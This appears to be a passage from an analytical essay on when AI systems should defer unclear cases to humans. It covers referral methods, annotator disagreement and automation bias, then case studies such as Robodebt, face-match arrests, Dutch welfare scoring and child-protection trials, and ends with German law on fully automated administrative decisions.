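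"Open-ended" also covers two different difficulties. Designing an app has many possible answers, but people can often tell a good one from a bad one, and a better model should produce more good ones. Deciding whether mockery of a religion is hateful has only two possible answers, and people dispute which is right. If a test counts matches with annotators, a model that became much better at understanding the mockery, its author and its audience might still score no higher, because the annotators would be just as divided. Detecting that improvement would take a different kind of test, such as asking people on each side whether the model had stated their reasons fairly.

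## Sending unclear cases to people instead of closing off whole fields

Most fields contain many clear cases and some unclear ones, so the main alternative to banning AI from a field is to let a system decide the clear cases and refer the rest to people. Whether this works better than a ban depends on how reliably the system picks out the unclear cases and on what people then do with them.

### When a referral is worth its cost

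In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed when a classifier should abstain. Set the cost of a wrong label at 1 and the cost of referring a case to a person at c. If the classifier's likeliest label has probability p of being right, using that label costs 1 − p on average. Under Chow's rule, the system refers a case when labelling it would cost more than referring it:

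refer if 1 − p > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for a referral and 1 for a wrong label. The system should then label a case only if the label is more than 80% likely to be right, and the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. With only two possible labels, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a referral with a penalty above 0.5 is never worthwhile. The penalty can also vary from case to case, as in the general version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a reviewer may need seconds for an online comment and days for an asylum claim.

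Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, and referring a case to a person counts as a tenth of an error. The system errs on 2% of the 7,000 clear cases and 34% of the 3,000 unclear ones. (Language models missed the majority label about that often when three people disagreed on how to label a political text.) Automating everything produces 7,000 × 0.02 + 3,000 × 0.34 = 1,160 errors. Referring the unclear cases replaces 1,020 of those errors with the equivalent of 3,000 × 0.1 = 300, plus any errors the reviewers make. A ban sends all 10,000 cases to people.

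| Policy | Cost if reviewers are always right | Cost if reviewers err as often as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| Refer the 3,000 unclear cases | 440 | 1,460 |
| Ban AI and refer all 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,160 |

Chow's rule in its simple form assumes that reviewers are always right. If they aren't, the penalty for a referral must also include their error rate, and referring the unclear cases reduces the total penalty only if reviewers get fewer than 24% of them wrong.

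If reviewers err as often as the model, each referral adds a penalty of 0.1 without improving accuracy. Referral then needs another justification, such as giving the affected person a hearing or having an official who can answer for the decision. For a contested category such as "hateful", reasons like these may be the only ones available, because people who disagree about what the word means also disagree about which decisions are errors.

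Referral costs less than a ban in both columns, but the example assumes that the system finds every unclear case. Each case it misses costs 0.34 on average instead of 0.1. Even with perfect reviewers, referral would cost as much as a ban if the system missed about 2,330 of the 3,000 unclear cases. The calculation also leaves out objections to AI that have nothing to do with errors, such as Weizenbaum's.

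### Choosing which cases to refer

Chow's rule needs the exact probability that a label is right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has this in practice, so developers use substitutes. The simplest is selective classification. Developers train a classifier as usual and treat the probability it gives to its most likely label as a confidence score. They run it on labelled items held back from training and find the score that separates, say, the most confident 90% from the rest. In use, the system labels cases above that threshold and refers the rest to people. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases the number of referrals.

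*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to refer a case. The case may be ambiguous, with similar cases labelled differently, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A confidence score can miss cases of the second kind, such as Fuller's war-memorial truck.

Learning to defer also takes the reviewer's abilities into account. As *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) explains, developers train the system on items that have both a true label and an expert's answer, and the system learns to keep the combined penalty for errors and referrals low. One version trains a second model to predict when the expert will be wrong, then compares the expert's chance of being right with the system's own. Such a system may decide a hard case itself because people find it just as hard. In the worked example,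 it would refer no cases to reviewers who err as often as the model.

For a contested category, the "true" label is usually the majority label. A reviewer who holds a minority view would therefore look unreliable, and the system would learn to send that person fewer cases.

Choosing between a person and a model can also waste the information the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an invented task in which two yes/no facts together determine the right class. The model receives one fact and the person receives the other, so they can reliably give the right answer only by combining their information. High accuracy can also mislead when people are doing nearly all the work. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), one method with 20 human annotators available referred at least 99% of the images to them.

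Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible labels, in four steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the model did not train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the stored label, so that a high score means the model did badly.
2. Find the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and keep those that do not exceed this value.
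4. If exactly one label remains, let the system decide. Otherwise, refer the case.

If new cases resemble the ones set aside, the labels kept will include the right one about 90% of the time, even if the model is poor. But this is an average over all cases, and the system may do worse on those it decides itself. Suppose there are two possible labels and both remain for 30 cases in 100. One of the two must be right, so all ten misses fall among the 70 cases the system decides, an error rate of about 14%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give error guarantees for classifiers that can abstain, though a stricter limit on errors still means referring more cases to people.

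### Whether systems can identify disputed cases

All these methods are designed to find cases where the model may give the wrong label, which are not always the cases that people dispute. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item that 60% of people label one way and 40% another. A model can correctly predict the majority label with complete confidence and give no sign that 40% of people disagree. A referral system that relies on this confidence would decide the case without sending it to a person.

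The evidence that image models' confidence tracks human disagreement is weak, though stronger for facial expressions than for objects. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* tested eight models on the small photographs of CIFAR-10H and on pictures of facial expressions. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 for objects and 0.41 to 0.55 for expressions, where 1 is a perfect match. All eight models agreed on 93% of the objects that people labelled unanimously, but also on 78% of those on which people disagreed. For expressions the figures were 81% and 46%, so disagreement between models was a more useful warning of human disagreement for expressions than for objects.

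The results for objects look worse than they are, because a single slip among about 51 annotators was enough to count an image as disputed. The models agreed on 5,044 images that people disagreed about, but only eight of those were misclassified by most of the models, so sending them all to reviewers would mostly have wasted the reviewers' time. The results for expressions are more worrying. A system that handled only the faces on which the models' average confidence exceeded 0.95 would have covered about half of the faces, and people disagreed about those only about a third less than about the whole set.

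The evidence on whether language models can predict human disagreement is mixed. Ni and colleagues asked models what proportion of annotators would choose each label, rather than relying on the models' confidence, and compared the predicted disagreement with the real disagreement. For hate speech, the best language model reached a correlation of 0.46, while a much smaller model trained on thousands of posts with several human labels each reached 0.55. For judgments of which of two chatbot answers was more helpful, the correlation was only 0.23 for the best language model and close to zero for the small models.

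On the most disputed items, models trained to reason through problems with a single right answer came closer to the real split than comparable models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that these models' reasoning usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

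A system can also learn to predict disagreement directly from the text. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used arguments that annotators had labelled with the human values behind them. One argument favoured a multi-party system because it would bring in fresh ideas, which one reader might see as an appeal to equal opportunity and another as an appeal to achievement and security. The researchers took the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common and tried to predict when at least one would differ from the others.

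A model trained directly to predict when annotators would disagree had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's answer first and then comparing the predictions scored only 0.25 to 0.36, perhaps because a small mistake about one annotator is enough to create or hide a disagreement. The direct method is promising, but the model learned when four specific people would disagree, and a different four might disagree about other arguments.

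Developers can also train the classifier to give lower confidence on cases where people disagree. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, found that models trained on majority labels gave nearly full confidence even on disputed texts. They then trained the models to give a confidence that matched the share of annotators who chose the label. For sarcasm, the average gap between one model's confidence and that share fell from 31 percentage points to 13, while accuracy stayed at about 85%. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also found that training on the spread of human labels lowered confidence on ambiguous handwritten digits.

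This training may have to be repeated for each task. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on emotions and tested it on sarcasm, the gap was still 30 points. The training also requires developers to keep several labels per item.

Asking a single annotator how sure they are is not a good substitute for checking whether several annotators agree, because people can be fairly sure of their answers and still disagree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studied annotators who judged whether a statement followed from a text or a picture. They were less confident about items that divided them, but their confidence was generally high.

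### What happens when people review the cases

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a system's output even when the information needed to spot its mistake is available. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Correct suggestions probably raised the 82% and 80% figures above what the radiologists would have scored unaided, so the wrong suggestions may have reduced unaided accuracy by less than these differences.

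However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below what people achieved without AI. Explaining a recommendation does not reliably help, and it sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

Reviewers also let unfair recommendations through. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some saw advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the second group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either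 system. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, which gave them a reason to follow any system that predicted performance. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

Such findings count more against decision support than against abstention, because the radiologists and recruiters saw a recommendation, whereas a system that abstains can refer a case without one. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which showing reviewers the model's prediction for a referred case influenced their answers. Withholding the prediction is an easy remedy, but reviewers then face the hardest cases without help.

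The choice of which cases to refer can affect reviewers, who may see an unusual mix of cases without knowing it. Pesenti and colleagues tested three referral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up 3% of the training data. When the methods referred about 10% of all scans, they referred 38% to 48% of the scans in that rare class.

Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each correctly classified 72% of the smooth ones. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, that fell to 62%. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that long runs of the same answer made people doubt themselves and switch. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the participants were not experts. Telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven is an easy precaution.

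In other trials, people added something useful or at least kept their independence. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Without an algorithm's score, staff chose to investigate reports about Black children 20 percentage points more often than reports about other children. The gap was smaller when staff saw the score, and smaller than the researchers' estimate for the algorithm acting alone. This counts against the view that reviewers only copy the machine, though it does not prove that staff investigated the right families. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot prepared material for consultations, and researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who received it from those of doctors who did not.

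People who judge independently can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

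Most of these trials need a right answer to measure whether reviewers improve on the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which concerns college admissions, proposes a test that does not need one. Researchers show reviewers different scores for the same applicant and see whether the decision changes. If arbitrary changes in the score often change the decision, the reviewers are not judging independently, however merit is defined.

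*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case review turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) also considers that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. In the worked example, raising the referral rate from 30% to 50% would catch more of the unclear cases if the system had missed some, but the same staff would have 40% less time for each referred case.

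### Letting a chosen panel decide

A system could also report how people's judgements are spread, or predict what a particular panel would decide. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed one such method, jury learning, in 2022. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system predicts the verdict of annotators who fit that description. In their study, juries composed by practitioners gave different results from an ordinary classifier on 14% of items.

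Jury learning requires personal details about annotators, such as their race and politics, which many datasets lack. Belay and colleagues instead group annotators who tend to give the same labels. For a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for example, they divided 11 annotators into three groups and trained a model to predict each group's label. Across 40 datasets, this method generally predicted labels better than training on majority labels or modelling every annotator separately.

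But Belay and colleagues scored their method against the majority label, so the improvement does not show that the method represents minorities better. They also set the number of groups by how many people had labelled each item, preferring an odd number to avoid ties, so three groups need not correspond to three real points of view.

Predicted jurors may also miss disagreements. In the study of value-laden arguments, models of individual annotators were poor at predicting when those annotators would disagree. Members of the same group can disagree too, as the two autistic adults who labelled ableist sentences did. Predicted jurors also can't change their minds after hearing each other's reasons.

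The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the panel, and that choice can decide the case. Suppose a joke mocks a group that makes up 10% of a platform's users, and 80% of the group find it hateful, compared with 30% of everyone else. On a panel that mirrors all users, 35% would favour removing the joke (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3), so it would stay up. If half the panel came from the group, 55% would favour removal and the joke would come down. The predictions of what people think could be perfectly accurate in both cases.

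Somebody also has to choose how many votes are enough for removal. Guerdan and colleagues call this cutoff "a policy determination". If the cutoff were only 30% of the votes, either panel would remove the joke.

An ordinary classifier involves the same choices, because its majority labels come from whichever annotators the developer hired. Jury learning makes these choices explicit, so users or a regulator can object to them. Courts draw names at random to make it harder to pick a favourable jury. A platform could do the same, but it would first have to decide whether to draw from all its users, from one country or from the people the joke is about.

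## What happened when such systems were put to use

Systems with clear-cut categories have not reliably worked well. Post offices have used machines to read addresses for decades with little trouble. Australia's Robodebt scheme also dealt with a question that had a clear-cut answer, but it wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. In contested fields, some systems did serious harm, while others brought measurable benefits, mostly by advising the people who made the final decision.

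| | Largely worked | Did serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp category | Reading addresses and number plates, routine tax assessment | Robodebt, arrests after mistaken face matches |
| Contested category | Flagging edits for Wikipedia's moderators, risk scores for child-protection staff | Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands, automated removal of posts |

Nobody can calculate failure rates from a table of known cases. Journalists and courts investigate the systems that people complain about, and nobody has counted the ones that cause no trouble, such as machines that sort letters correctly. Ten known scandals might mean that one system in ten failed, or one in a thousand. Most failures also have several causes. Bad data, weak appeals processes or a mistaken reading of the law can ruin a system whether or not people dispute its categories.

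### Addresses, number plates and tax returns

By 2013 the US Postal Service's machines could read about 98% of handwritten addresses and 99.5% of printed ones, as Ron Nixon reported in *The New York Times* that year. When a machine could not read an address, it sent a picture to an employee, who typed the address in. As the machines improved, the Postal Service closed all but two of the 55 centres where employees did this work. This is abstention on a very large scale, and it works partly because the category is clear-cut and partly because mistakes do little harm, since a misrouted letter usually just arrives late.

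Reading a number plate is as clear-cut a task as reading a postcode, but a mistake can do far more damage. In 2009 a San Francisco police camera misread a 3 as a 7 and matched Denise Green's car to a stolen vehicle. Officers held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her. Nobody had checked the match before stopping her, although the stolen vehicle was a grey truck and hers was a burgundy saloon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful, and the city later paid her $495,000.

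Such incidents are rare, even though misreadings are common. A camera network that reads 50 million plates a day with 97% accuracy misreads 1.5 million of them. Most misreadings are harmless because the misread plate doesn't match a wanted vehicle, and an officer can catch most of the others by looking at the photograph.

In Denmark and Norway, tax authorities calculate most employees' tax from figures that employers and banks report, then give each taxpayer a completed return to check. Independent error rates for these systems are hard to find, so the main evidence that they work is the absence of large scandals. They have one clear advantage in that the tax is on annual income, which the authorities have on record.

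### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread each total evenly over the fortnights and, unless the person proved otherwise, treated the result as what they had earned.

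Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages exactly A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she received benefits, even though she owes nothing.

*Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and in 2020 the government reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government more than all the debts it had raised, with the total above A$2.4 billion according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever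 class action settlement approved* (2026).

Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Extracts from her findings published by Self-Employed Australia describe another mistake. Officials knew that hundreds of thousands of people's records did not match the tax office's, and seem to have assumed that there were as many debts to recover, though a mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year and had probably found most of the real overpayments.

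A weak appeals process kept the scheme going. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Some recipients could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials flag tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues, and that a new review body publish the important ones. Only two of its 57 recommendations directly concern automated decisions. They call for a clear route to review, plain explanations and published algorithms, and suggest a body to audit such systems, but they do not call for a ban.

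A regulator would have approved Robodebt if the only test was whether "overpaid" is a clear-cut category, but would have rejected it after checking whether the system measured fortnightly income, as the law required.

Michigan's computer system for unemployment benefits falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Whether two income figures differ is a clear-cut question, but fraud also requires intent, and the system inferred intent from mismatched records or unanswered questionnaires. When the state reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone, it overturned 93% of them.

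### Mistaken arrests after face matches

Police have arrested the wrong people after using face-matching software, even though whether two photographs show the same person is a question of fact. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. The software had compared a poor-quality image from the shop's security video with a state database and returned his old driving-licence photograph as a possible match. Police put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft picked it out. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In a 2024 settlement the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face match or a line-up that follows directly from one.

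The size of the database explains much of the problem. If software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search through 10 million photographs will produce about ten wrong candidates. Even if the software also finds the thief, he will be only one of about 11 candidates. A line-up does little to correct this, because the software has selected people who look like the thief, and a witness may choose the wrong person for the same reason.

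In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

*The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after facial recognition matches, often without taking basic steps such as checking an alibi. A few months later, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In these cases a person had reviewed the match, and a simple check would probably have revealed the error.

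London's police have reported much better results with live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than 3 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, of which they counted ten as false. They made 962 arrests. The list is far smaller than a national database, and an officer can compare the photograph with the person on the spot. But the figures come from the police and do not show how many wanted people the cameras missed. The objection that the police should not be scanning millions of faces at all does not depend on how accurate the cameras are.

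### Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have used several systems to choose which benefit recipients to investigate. In the worst scandal, which spanned six years, they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

An algorithm helped choose which families to check, but the way officials and courts read the law caused much of the damage. For years they held that parents who made even a small mistake had to repay the whole year's benefit. A missing signature could lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros, and most appeals failed. A better algorithm would have spared some families an investigation but would not have changed this rule.

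In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a national system that combined government records to find possible fraud. The court ruled that the system violated the right to private life, largely because it was too opaque for anyone to check. Rotterdam abandoned a scoring system that journalists later found to be biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Its inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, so the scores were based partly on judgments that many people would dispute.

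Amsterdam tried to avoid all this with a system called Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications and decided which ones investigators should examine. The city used an unusually transparent type of model with 15 inputs, excluded gender and nationality, tested for bias and shared the code with reporters. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

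| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, no adjustment can equalise all of these measures while the model still makes mistakes. The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable choice, but it meant that the audit, too, relied on a contested concept.

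The city then changed how much weight different applicants had in the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In tests the new version also seemed better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. But when the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing them. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the original bias. The city ended the project that November.

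It is hard to say how much of this failure came from a contested category. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy", the label the model was trained to predict, was open to subjective interpretation. But a simpler explanation for the excess of flags is that more than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model therefore predicted far too many problem cases. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have solved this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

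The reversal of the bias is more puzzling, though chance may have contributed. Suppose the trial included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 146 were wrongly flagged. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in 12. A longer trial could have shown whether the reversal was due to chance, and the project's manager wanted another year. But the city would have been testing a possibly discriminatory system on people who needed money and whose bank records investigators could demand or whose homes they could visit.

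The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a council representing benefit recipients opposed the project from the start, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection would apply equally if the label were perfectly clear. The project cost roughly €500,000. When it ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

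Hilde Weerts, an algorithmic fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that a general problem with such trials is that people can only really establish that an algorithm discriminates after it has done so. She finds it hard to say whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all, and suggests that they might do better to prevent fraud.

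### Automated removal of posts

Social media companies' figures on hate speech are easy to misread. In 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found about 97% before any user complained. Internal documents published by *The Wall Street Journal* that year included an estimate that the company was removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Both figures can be right. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, including 39 that its systems found before anyone complained, the first figure is 97.5% even though 96% of the hateful posts stay up.

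In 2020, the pandemic kept many YouTube moderators at home, so the company let its systems remove more videos without human review. Removals roughly doubled, to 11.4 million in three months. Users appealed about 325,000 of them and YouTube reversed about half, compared with about a quarter of 166,000 appeals in the previous quarter. The share of all removals that it reversed therefore rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The true error rates were probably higher, since most people never appeal. The removals were for violations of every kind of rule, so the figures are weak evidence about hate speech in particular.

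In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. It limited automatic detection to serious violations such as terrorism and mostly waited for users to report the rest. Meta later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half within a few months, and that most kinds of prohibited content had become no more common, though bullying had increased slightly. The results seem to favour less automation, but Meta had also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct. Fewer posts therefore counted as violations, which would make both figures look better even if the system had not improved.

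There is also evidence that automated removal can help. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West examined 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments that scored just above the system's threshold for deletion with comments that scored just below it. The two groups were nearly alike, so later differences probably came from the deletion. In threads of up to 20 comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the conversation. Hiding a comment without deleting it had no clear effect. However, the researchers measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted. The study therefore shows that people moved closer to Facebook's standard, which is a benefit only if one accepts that standard.

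### Flags for human moderators

Wikipedia provides a good test of a system that only advises. Volunteers review edits and undo the ones they consider damaging, a judgment on which reasonable editors can differ. An algorithm scores each edit and flags those most likely to be damaging. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2021), TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker compared edits just above and just below the score that triggered a flag.

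Volunteers undid edits more often when the algorithm had marked them, especially if an established editor had written them. Without a mark, volunteers tended to rely on clues such as whether the writer had an account, so they paid more attention to newcomers and missed bad edits by regular contributors. Other editors were also less likely to reverse a volunteer's decision about a marked edit, which suggests that the marks led to decisions the community accepted. This is weaker evidence that the decisions were right, because editors might have accepted a decision more readily when the algorithm seemed to support it.

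The setting was unusually favourable because anyone can see an edit, its history and the reasons for undoing it, and can restore it within seconds. A user whose post is removed from a commercial platform can usually do none of these things.

### When a system predicts what someone will do

Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation of why some systems that make decisions about people fail. They criticise "predictive optimization", in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an organisation bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Robodebt does not fit this definition because it applied a fixed formula. Smart Check fits only partly because it learned from caseworkers' judgments of past applications. Wang and colleagues chose eight consequential examples from 47 candidates and found full or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each.

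One flaw is that a system may measure something other than what the decision is about, as when ImpactPro predicted costs instead of medical need. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool to help them decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The tool has predicted whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of repeated reports within two years. Both outcomes depend partly on how officials and neighbours treat the family. If officials remove children from poor families more readily, a model can accurately predict those removals and still exaggerate the danger to the children. People also disagree about when the effects of poverty count as neglect.

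Another flaw is that a correct prediction may not show what to do. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring will not keep her. In one hospital dataset, patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission because doctors had given them intensive care. A hospital that treated them as low-risk would withdraw the care that had lowered their risk.

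Predictions can also be much less accurate in use than in a developer's tests. Epic, a health technology company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the company claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83, but independent researchers later measured 0.63. Sepsis is mainly a medical matter, so a dispute over values does not explain this failure.

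Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. This might prevent some accidents, but families could not plan ahead, and teenagers from poorer areas might have to wait longer for a licence. A minimum age is cruder, but everyone knows when they will reach it. People might reasonably prefer a less accurate rule for these reasons, but the example is of little help with decisions for which no simple rule exists, such as which of two troubled families to visit first.

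Recht replies by citing the long record of simple statistical rules matching or beating experts. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess wanted to make parole more generous and less dependent on biased officials. Wang and colleagues object that predicting risk does not explain why people offend or how to help them. That is true, but a parole board has to decide before anyone has a full explanation, and its members make predictions whether or not they use a formula.

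Other critics think Wang and colleagues concede too much. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that making good decisions does not by itself give anyone the right to make them. Someone who would manage a friend's money better than the friend is still not entitled to take it over. They acknowledge that Wang and colleagues treat accuracy and fairness as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy, but worry that focusing on these distracts from the question of who authorised the decision-maker. Their objection would apply to an unauthorised system even if its categories were perfectly clear.

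### Trials in child protection

Two randomised trials provide the best evidence that prediction can help in a contested field. The field experiment in *Better Together?* covered 4,681 reports to child-protection staff in an American county. For some of the reports, staff could see a score from 1 to 20 showing how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Foster care placement is much like the outcome that Wang and colleagues criticise, but the researchers also checked hospital records, which did not depend on staff decisions in the same way.

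Injury-related hospitalisations fell by 29%, or six percentage points, when staff had access to the score. Staff seem to have spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more on the new allegation. They did not investigate more families overall, and the improvement did not come simply from investigating the children with the highest scores. A flawed measure of maltreatment can still be useful to people who know what it leaves out.

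Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report similar results from 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, they arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. The fall in reports is harder to interpret than the fall in hospitalisations, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that might have been reported. It also does not show whether the extra placements were good for the children.

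These trials are strong evidence against the claim that such systems inevitably fail, but they are also the kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues want developers to provide. Because people made every decision, the trials count against the strong form of the proposal but not the weak form. *Better Together?* also estimated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone. Staff who had the score prevented harm at least as well, though the estimates were imprecise. Requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped, because staff could pick out high-scoring children who later came to little harm.

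## Laws that allow full automation only where no discretion is left

Long before the current debate about AI, governments had to decide which official decisions a computer could issue alone. German authorities automated routine procedures in finance, social affairs and staff management in the 1960s. Administrative law usually allows a computer to decide alone only where an official would have no discretion, a rule that resembles the weak form of the proposal. Such laws sort decisions by how much discretion an official has, which often, but not always, matches how clear the category is.

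### Germany's section 35a

In Germany, the general rule since 2017 has been section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's online copy, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. It lets automatic equipment issue an administrative act entirely by itself if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An administrative act is a binding official decision, such as a building permit or a fee notice.

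Under the first condition, only lawmakers may choose which procedures are suitable for full automation, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany*. An agency that wants to automate its permits therefore needs a legal provision specifically for permits, even if the permits are simple.

The other condition covers two kinds of freedom that German lawyers distinguish. Discretion is freedom over what to do once the legal requirements are met. If someone builds a garage without a permit, the authority may order its demolition or lawfully leave it standing. A margin of appreciation is freedom in judging whether a requirement is met. If a law student challenges the grade on an essay, a court will check that the examiners followed the procedure and ignored irrelevant matters, but it will generally not replace their grade with its own.

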